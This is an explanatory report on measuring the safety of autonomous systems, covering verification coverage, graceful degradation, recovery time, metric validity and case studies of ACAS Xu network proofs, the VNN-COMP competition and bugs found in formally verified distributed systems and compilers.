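# Measuring the safety of autonomous systems: verification coverage, graceful degradation and recovery time

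## What coverage, degradation and recovery time measure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human control, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or a software agent built on an AI model. Developers have to convince regulators, customers and the public that these systems are safe enough to use, and most of those people want a number. Three measures come up often. Verification coverage is the share of safety requirements that engineers have mathematically proved the system meets. Graceful degradation means that when something fails, the system loses function in limited, safe steps instead of collapsing suddenly. Recovery time is how long the system takes to return to a good state after a failure.

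### Hazards, proofs and safety cases

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines so that people can stay out of them. GPS does not reach the tunnels and the drone may lose its signal, so the project centred on a fallback, the behaviour a system switches to when it cannot carry on normally. After a failure, the drone retraces its path and lands.

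Flying too close to a tunnel wall is one of the hazards on that project's list. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on a hazard analysis method called STPA, defines it as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions outside the system. A drone a few centimetres from the rock is in a hazardous state even if it returns undamaged. Engineers record the hazards they can think of in a hazard log.

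A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. It might include a safety property such as "The drone always stays at least one metre from any surface". *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) defines formal verification as the use of mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a system is correct with respect to such a specification. The engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment (the world model) and the property. The result is either a proof or a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the property.

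Testing covers only the runs that somebody tried, while a proof covers every run that the models allow, which can be infinitely many. But if the world model caps the draught in the tunnel at five metres per second, the proof doesn't cover a draught of eight. Farrell and colleagues describe a mismatch between models and hardware in a robotic arm for grabbing space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, and tests on a physical testbed then revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

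Two more terms define the scope of any such claim. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, which for the drone might be dry tunnels above a certain width. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include proofs, test results, hazard analyses and operating records.

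### Coverage is a fraction, so what is underneath?

The simplest coverage figure is property coverage:

property coverage = properties proved ÷ properties specified

Some developers count tested properties as well as proved ones. Either way the denominator is a list that the developer wrote.

The same proofs can give different coverage figures, depending on what is counted. Suppose a drone's specification contains 10 safety properties, all proved, so its property coverage is 100%. If those properties rule out only 8 of the 40 entries in the drone's hazard log, its coverage of logged hazards is 20%.

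Hazards are not equally bad, though, so a plain count can mislead in either direction. The fairer figure weights each hazard by its risk *r*, the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity:

hazard coverage = sum of *r* over the hazards ruled out ÷ sum of *r* over all real hazards

Suppose the logged hazards carry 100 units of risk, with the two worst carrying 25 each and the other 38 sharing the remaining 50 equally. The proofs remove about 58 units if the 8 hazards ruled out include both of the worst, and about 11 if they include neither. "All real hazards" also includes those that nobody logged. If these carry another 50 units, the proofs remove only about 39% or 7% of the total risk.

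| Denominator | Ruled out or proved | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified properties | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Hazards in the log | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Logged risk, two worst hazards ruled out | 58 | 100 | 58% |
| Logged risk, neither ruled out | 11 | 100 | 11% |
| All risk, two worst hazards ruled out | 58 | 150 | 39% |
| All risk, neither ruled out | 11 | 150 | 7% |

Nobody can fill in the last two rows for a real system, because they depend on undiscovered hazards. There is evidence that hazard analyses miss a large share of hazards. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same blood-clotting clinic on the same day, each using a different hazard-finding method, with matched teams and the same facilitators. One method produced 61 risks and the other 72, and fewer than half of the risks on each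 list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already found through staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

Those counts allow a rough estimate of the total number of risks. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The same calculation for lists of 61 and 72 risks, with an overlap of at most about 30, gives a total of at least 146, so the longer list would contain at most half of them. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds here, and Potts and colleagues matched risks loosely, so the 146 is only an indication. The shared facilitators probably increased the overlap, which would make the estimate too low.

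The same problem is more severe for AI models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests that score a model's behaviour) and found that 81% test only risks their designers had defined beforehand. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues also weight real scores by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often real users send such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older chat model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. After weighting, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate.

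Coverage can also be measured as a share of the situations that the vehicle may meet. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) starts from a grid of such situations, then uses formal verification to find the most critical ones. This takes the environment into account, which a list of properties may not, but someone still has to choose which situations the grid includes.

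### Degradation is a curve

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity *s* of a fault or disturbance:

D(*s*) = 100 × performance at severity *s* ÷ performance with no fault

A curve of performance against severity that slopes gently, rather than dropping suddenly, suggests graceful degradation. People usually summarize the curve with one number, either its average height or the severity at which it falls below some minimum.

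Average speed across levels of sensor failure can give the less safe machine a higher score. For example, two drones have four sensors each, which fail one by one. Drone A flies at 100% of normal speed with four sensors, 80% with three and 50% with two, then lands when only one is left. Drone B flies at full speed until only one sensor is left, then crashes. A's controlled landing and B's crash both count as zero, so A averages 57.5 and B averages 75.

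So the curve needs an accompanying record of which states are hazardous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, similarly calls for explicit limits on what a robot may do in a degraded mode, such as a lower speed or a smaller workspace, rather than treating that mode as ordinary operation with worse performance. Halting is not always safe either, because a robot that is holding up a person can harm them by stopping immediately.

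The developer also chooses which faults to plot on the horizontal axis. A curve for lost sensors gives no information about draughts or dust, and choosing mild faults will make the degradation look favourable.

### Recovery time is an interval

Recovery time has the shortest formula of the three:

*T* = time of the chosen end event − time of the chosen start event

Recovery time depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. Suppose a fault enters a system at 9:00 and causes its first harm at 9:10. Staff notice it at 9:30, contain it at 9:40, repair it by noon and restore normal service at 15:00. The recovery time is ten minutes if measured from detection to containment, but six hours if measured from fault to normal service. Both are valid, which is why MTTR, a common abbreviation for an average of such times, has competing meanings.

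The end event can also come too early. If *T* ends at restart, a robot that restarts in two seconds with a miscalibrated arm has a short *T*, even though it isn't ready to resume work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says recovery should restore the conditions a task depends on before work resumes, for instance by recalibrating a sensor or having a person inspect the machine.

### The resilience triangle

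In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues, writing about communities hit by earthquakes, proposed a measure that joins the depth of a failure to its duration. Let *Q*(*t*) be the quality of a service at time *t*, as a percentage of normal. The loss of resilience is the shortfall added up from the moment of the shock, *t*₀, to full recovery, *t*₁:

*R* = ∫ [100 − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

If quality drops at once and recovers in a straight line, the lost area *R* is a triangle. Its height is the initial drop, which is 100 − D(*s*) for a shock of severity *s* if the degradation curve plots the same service. Its base is the recovery time *T*, measured from the shock to the return of normal service, so *R* = ½ × (100 − D(*s*)) × *T*. An engineer can reduce *R* by making the initial drop smaller or the recovery faster, and can use the formula to compare the two.

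That is useful for budgeting, but it hides how far service fell and how long recovery took. A service that falls to 40% and takes 10 hours to recover loses ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point hours, and so does one that falls to 90% and takes 60 hours. The two may be nearly equivalent for a water company, but they are not for a hospital ventilator. *Q* also measures service but not harm, so a drone that lands safely at the first sign of trouble accumulates a large *R*, while one that flies on in a hazardous state accumulates none until it crashes.

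### What a safety measure should be able to do

A good safety measure should track what it claims to measure, predict real failures, vary little enough by chance that a change in it is meaningful, and stay informative once people have a reason to improve the number. Few measures have been tested for all four properties, but the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) has. TRIR is the number of work injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, and American companies have used it for about fifty years.

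A score has construct validity if it tracks the attribute it is meant to measure, which researchers call the construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 56 benchmarks by running 53 AI models on them. Two tests of bias should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should be less similar to the ranking from tests of reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. BBQ-accuracy, a well-known bias score, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Weak agreement means that a buyer cannot swap one "bias" score for another. It does not prove that any one test is bad, because two designers may hold different and defensible ideas of what bias is.

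Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts the failures it is supposed to stand for. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed monthly records from ten construction companies and found no association between the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths, although companies had long assumed that fewer small injuries meant fewer fatal ones. However, SHP's *Safety Metrics*, a trade-press article otherwise cautious about such rates, cites US government research on mining in which injury rates did predict later fatal events across a very large dataset. Perhaps the rate helps predict deaths across a whole industry, but far too weakly to be useful for one contractor in one year. For AI models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict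 real-world behaviour.

Rare events cause the most trouble for a measure's stability. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with one that had 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. These records can't show which company is safer, because the plausible ranges overlap, at 0.69 to 2.95 for the first and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. In the companies' own data, 96–98% of the variation in TRIR was chance, and forecasting anything took at least 100 months of records. A recovery time averaged over three incidents has the same weakness. Property coverage is stable, because checking the same proof again gives the same result. But a stable measure isn't necessarily valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to cover.

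Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once it becomes a target. Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 72 companies for the *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* and were told that this happens where managers' pay depends on injury rates. Workers grow afraid to report injuries, and managers try to get an injury reclassified instead of learning from it. Among 29 companies with suitable data, the recorded rate rose by about 30% at those that recognised TRIR's flaws and considered other measures. The researchers attribute the rise to more honest reporting.

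That reading is plausible, but the data show only a correlation. The same report credits a hazard-spotting aid called the Energy Wheel with a 43% fall in TRIR. It treats this fall as a real drop in injuries, while it treats a rise as a sign of better reporting. Both interpretations may be right, but someone who had only the TRIR could not tell whether injuries or reporting had changed.

Coverage, degradation and recovery time can all be made to look better without making the system safer. If engineers have proved 10 of 12 properties, deleting the two hard ones from the specification raises coverage from 83% to 100% without changing the drone. Measured recovery time falls if the clock starts at detection rather than when the fault occurs, and falls further if detection is slow and the fault has partly cleared by then.

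### Why people want the numbers anyway

The companies that Oguz Erkal and colleagues surveyed like injury rates because the rates are easy to collect and compare, and because clients ask for them. AI benchmark scores have a similar role. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), they shape pre-release checks, procurement guidelines and published descriptions of models.

A better reason to use these measures is that serious accidents are rare, and waiting for enough of them to compare two systems means letting them happen. A proof or a fault-injection test, in which engineers break something on purpose, provides evidence before anyone gets hurt. Numbers also let a regulator set a limit in advance, as engineers already do when they assign a target probability to dangerous failures of industrial equipment. Without a figure, a developer under commercial pressure can always argue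 that the system is safe enough. A safety performance indicator ties such a figure to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim is false.

People seldom stop using a metric, even when they know its faults. In the survey, 42 of the 45 companies that track injury rates without linking them to pay still report the total recordable incident rate (TRIR).

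## ACAS Xu: properties proved of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

One of the most popular test beds for proving properties of neural networks is a set of 45 small networks that choose turns for a drone when another aircraft comes near. Verification tools have now either proved or found a counterexample to each of its ten standard properties. But the networks can still steer a drone into the path of an aircraft that would otherwise have missed it.

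### A 2 GB table squeezed into 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer system designed to improve on it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table, which lists what to do for each combination of sensor readings (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017). The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, and training sets the numerical weights that connect them. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored one of the papers on this compression, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

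Each network takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- *v*_own, the drone's speed
- *v*_int, the intruder's speed

Each network outputs five scores, one for each piece of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which network runs, so there are 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

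### What the properties require

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Each specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the scores must meet everywhere in that region. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed threshold:

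ρ ≥ 55,947.691, *v*_own ≥ 1,145, *v*_int ≤ 60 ⟹ score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500

Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The network must advise some kind of turn:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980, *v*_int ≥ 960 ⟹ score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest

Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large, the previous advice was "weak left", the intruder is behind the drone on nearly the same heading, and both aircraft are flying at 600 or more. The network must then either repeat "weak left" or output "clear of conflict".

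### How a solver proves one

The units in these networks are ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes max(0, *x*), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. It has two modes, active and inactive, and is linear in each. Fixing the mode of all 300 units would reduce the whole network to a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, handles easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try.

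A network with one input *x*, two ReLUs and one output *y* is enough to show how a solver gets around this:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose the property is that *y* ≤ 1 whenever −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1.

1. The solver assumes the opposite and looks for an *x* in the range that gives *y* > 1. If there is none, the property holds.
2. It works out bounds. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That still leaves room for a violation.
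3. It splits on *h*₁ and tries the active mode, where *x* ≥ 0 and *h*₁ = *x*. Now −*x* cannot be positive, so *h*₂ = 0 without a second split. That makes *y* = *x*, which is at most 1, so this branch contains no violation.
4. It tries the inactive mode, where *x* ≤ 0 and *h*₁ = 0. Now *h*₂ = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.
5. Both branches are empty, so the property is proved for every one of the infinitely many values of *x*.

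One split was enough, although two units have four combinations of modes. On a real network, Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, skips far more combinations. It temporarily lets a unit's input and output disagree, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits only after working on the same unit five times. After splits on about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds often determined the modes of all the others. If the solver finds values that satisfy every equation, those values are a counterexample.

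### What held and what failed

Katz and colleagues did not check every property on every network, because some properties apply only to particular previous advice or vertical separations. Their results were as follows.

| Property | Networks checked | Held | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder; "clear" scores below threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: same situation; "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
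| 3: intruder ahead and approaching; turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: intruder ahead, moving away more slowly; turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: particular advice in particular regions | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7: large vertical separation; no strong turns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: large vertical separation; "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **All checks** | **171** | **130** | **36** | **5** |

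Property coverage was 76% if each property-network pair counts once, or 60% if a property counts only when it held on every network checked.

Katz and colleagues drew opposite conclusions about the two violated properties. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to imitate, and they expected retraining to correct it. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Their judgement is reasonable, but removing property 2 from the list would also raise coverage from 76% to 96%.

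The proofs were still useful because each one covers every input in its region, while the developers' earlier tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters left some inputs unchecked. Simulations had already shown signs of the fault behind property 8, and the solver confirmed it by finding an exact input that triggers it.

### From one output to a collision

All ten properties concern a single output of a single network, but a collision follows from dozens of consecutive outputs, each of which changes the situation the next one responds to. Researchers call analysis of single outputs open-loop and analysis of the whole sequence closed-loop. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the drone avoids collisions, and they identified that as future work.

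Property 3 shows that a network can satisfy a safety property without preventing a near miss. The property applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will pass in under a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 7 metres. If both aircraft are at the same height, a near miss is already unavoidable, even though all 42 networks checked advise a turn, as the property requires.

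Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They defined an unsafe state as a near mid-air collision, meaning no vertical separation and less than 500 feet (152 metres) of horizontal separation. They assumed, in the system's favour, that sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also assumed that the drone flies at constant speed and gets new advice every second.

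Instead of simulating encounters forwards, they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advice. Their first grid had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, use the equations of motion to calculate every state that the aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each. Keep only the ones where its output is the advice that leads into the cell.
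4. Repeat, going back another second each time. If no earlier states are left, the cell is unreachable. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay that path with the original network and no rounding. If the collision disappears, use a finer grid and try again.

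The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replays confirmed that the original networks also lead to collisions. In one case, the intruder comes up from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the drone flies at 114 (about 1,200 and 125 km/h). The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, so the two would miss each other without any advice. The networks then output right turns for almost a minute, which brings the drone back to within 77 metres of the intruder. In another case, the likely cause of the collision is a direction input that jumps from −π to π as the intruder passes directly behind the drone, even though the actual direction barely changes. The advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision.

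None of the ten properties constrains the networks at any second of that tail chase, because the speeds, angles and vertical separation all fall outside the regions where the properties apply. Those regions are small. Property 1 covers about 0.02% of the possible combinations of distance, angle and speed in the system's operational design domain, and property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Property 3 matters more than its size suggests, because the head-on encounters it covers are much more dangerous than most. Still, proving all ten properties would leave most of the domain unexamined.

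These collisions seem to be rare. In Bak and Tran's random simulations under the same assumptions, only about 17 in every 1.5 million runs with both aircraft at the same height ended in a collision. Nearly all of those involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder, and the simulations drew speeds evenly from the whole range rather than from real traffic. A risk-weighted measure of hazard coverage might therefore give these collisions little weight. But the simulations were misleading about which drone speeds are dangerous. In 150 million runs, no level-flight collision involved a drone faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

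The tail chase also matters even if it is rare. Engineers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that comparison while still causing some collisions that would not have happened without it.

These networks are an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the fielded system. They do show that a network can satisfy most of a sensible list of properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

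### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

Another limitation is that most verifiers model a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can matter when a property only just holds.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They tested local robustness, the property that no change to the pixels below a set size alters the network's classification. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove the property, then used the verifier to find the altered version that came closest to changing the classification. They added minute random changes to that version until rounding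 error changed the classification, which the verifier had supposedly proved impossible.

They tried this on 32 images from each of the two collections, with five common software routines for the network's arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Between 6 and 25 of the 32 colour photographs could be exploited, depending on the routine, although the network's weights were identical. A proof about the network may therefore hold on one processor but not on another.

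Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases don't estimate how often ordinary proofs are wrong. They also didn't test ACAS Xu, but Reluplex has the same weakness because it calculates in floating point for speed. Katz and colleagues added checks to limit the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that these do not guarantee a correct result.

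Jia and Rinard point out that proving the property for a slightly larger disturbance than necessary is not a guaranteed remedy, because nobody knows how large the margin has to be. A verifier can instead round every bound in the cautious direction, but the proof then holds only for the particular routine it models. Developers can also restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding errors are too small to change any result.

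### What "solved" means in the 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests them every year on a common set of problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

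The original ACAS Xu properties are now easy to verify. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 problems, and allows about two minutes for each. Three tools solved all 186, including the five checks that had timed out in 2017. Reluplex took more than two and a half hours on average for each network on which it proved property 1.

The table shows a selection of results for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool.

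| Benchmark | Weights per network | What the property requires | Proved | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a region | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 80% |
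| Drone flight controller | 275 | Stable flight | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | System stays within safe states | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Size is only one of the obstacles. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 properties of transformers less than a thousandth of that size, because their arithmetic is harder to bound. Other benchmarks include properties of networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid or the remaining life of an aircraft part. One requirement for the aircraft-part networks is monotonicity, meaning that the prediction must move in the right direction when an input changes.

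A "solved" percentage counts both proofs and counterexamples, since each earns a tool 10 points. That makes sense in a contest between verifiers, because both are correct answers, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of safety. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the road-sign classifier problems by finding 36 failures, and it proved no properties. On a newer set of 50 problems called "monotonic ACAS Xu", four tools scored 100% by showing that the property fails in every case. Across the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of 3,373 problems but proved only 59% of the properties.

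Even a reported proof requires trust in the tool. The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that none exists, so they penalise a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than any other entrant. ACT may be better at these networks, and no counterexample contradicts it. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

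The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. As verifiers become easier to write, checking their output independently becomes more important. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

The 2026 rules also deal with part of the rounding problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could in principle earn points for proving a property while another earned points for refuting it. To count against another tool's proof, a counterexample must now break the exact property on a fixed version of the software.

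### Can proofs cover the whole loop?

People who work on verification can fairly point out that Bak and Tran found the ACAS Xu collisions with a verification method, which can also show that a system is safe. When they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs never collides under their assumptions. The result is narrow, since the range starts close to the speed of sound and they found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof also doesn't carry over to the original networks, but a developer could install the rounding step in the aircraft so that the proof covers the system that flies. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance only slightly. The method also avoids the floating-point problem because it runs the network instead of reasoning about its arithmetic.

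Bak and Tran describe an earlier closed-loop proof by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer for a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft. That analysis took 227 hours of processor time, but the method can account for sensor error, inexact turns and a delay before the pilot responds, all of which Bak and Tran assumed did not occur.

A more general approach uses a one-step property to prove something about every future step. The developer defines a set of states and proves that every state in the set is safe and that the system's next state from any of them is also in the set. If the system starts in the set, it can never leave. The safety certificates in the competition use this idea, combining the network, the control policy and the equations of motion into a single problem that an ordinary verifier can handle. These certificates are still small,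 with two to six state variables. A list of single-output properties can therefore add up to a closed-loop guarantee if someone chooses them for that purpose, but the ten ACAS Xu properties were not chosen that way.

Closed-loop proofs depend more on the world model than single-output proofs do, because they require predicting how the aircraft will move. For example, the proofs for the competition's drone controller use a small neural network that only approximates the physics of flight. Even with a better solver, any proof of collision avoidance must also assume something about how the other aircraft will behave, because an intruder that is faster than the drone and manoeuvres to hit it can always succeed.

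## Verified distributed systems and compilers: where the bugs were found

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single outputs of small networks. Some ordinary software has much fuller proofs, which show that the core of a program always does what its specification requires. When researchers looked for bugs in several of these programs, most of the bugs they found were in the specifications, the tools and the unproved code around the core.

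### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs one service on several computers so that the service keeps running if one of them crashes. The computers keep their copies of the data consistent by following a protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Protocols are hard to implement correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a computer can crash at any step.

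*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep a group of servers synchronized so that they appear to users as a single machine. Chapar gives a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect before its cause. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and built a fuzzer, a program that automatically causes faults by duplicating messages or interrupting disk writes. They found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

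| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| **All bugs** | **4** | **8** | **4** | **16** |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Many came from false assumptions about the environment. For instance, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. Verdi erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

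One of the 11 is a borderline case. A Verdi function generated from proved code ran out of memory when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The tool bugs are more alarming for anyone who relies on a coverage figure. IronFleet's build tool could report success when the prover (the program that checks the proofs) had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. Together, the two bugs let any program pass, even one containing a statement that is false by definition, so property coverage would be 100% even though nothing had been proved.

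IronFleet's specification also omitted a requirement that the servers execute each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the check for duplicates, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Their definition may be defensible, but an application that relies on exactly-once execution could still count the same payment twice.

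The proofs did provide protection. A proved component can violate a proved property only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching fault that hides it. One year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. These were only 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals between verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are larger and have far more users. Proving the protocol seems to remove a stubborn kind of bug, but only a small share of all bugs.

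### Random programs against a verified compiler

Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same tests on verified and unverified ones. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool called Csmith that tests compilers for the C language as follows:

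1. Csmith writes a random program for which the C standard allows only one correct result.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. The tester runs each translation and compares the results.
4. If one result differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

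One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs in its unproved front end, which reads the source code, including one that made the compiler get a comparison with −1 wrong. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was correct for the modelled processor, but CompCert generated numbers too big for the real one's instructions, and the next program in the chain rejected them.

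Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong translations in its middle end, the stages that rewrite a program to make it faster. Csmith had exposed middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested, so this result is much more convincing than a clean result from an untried test. It covers only the programs that Csmith can generate, which leave out floating-point numbers, text strings and recursion.

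CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to some of the front-end code. Developers can therefore use bugs found just outside a proof to decide what to prove next.

### A published list of assumptions

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they list what the proofs take for granted:

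- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The hardware behaves as modelled, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory to be safe.
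- Secrets leak only through channels that the hardware model includes. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption.
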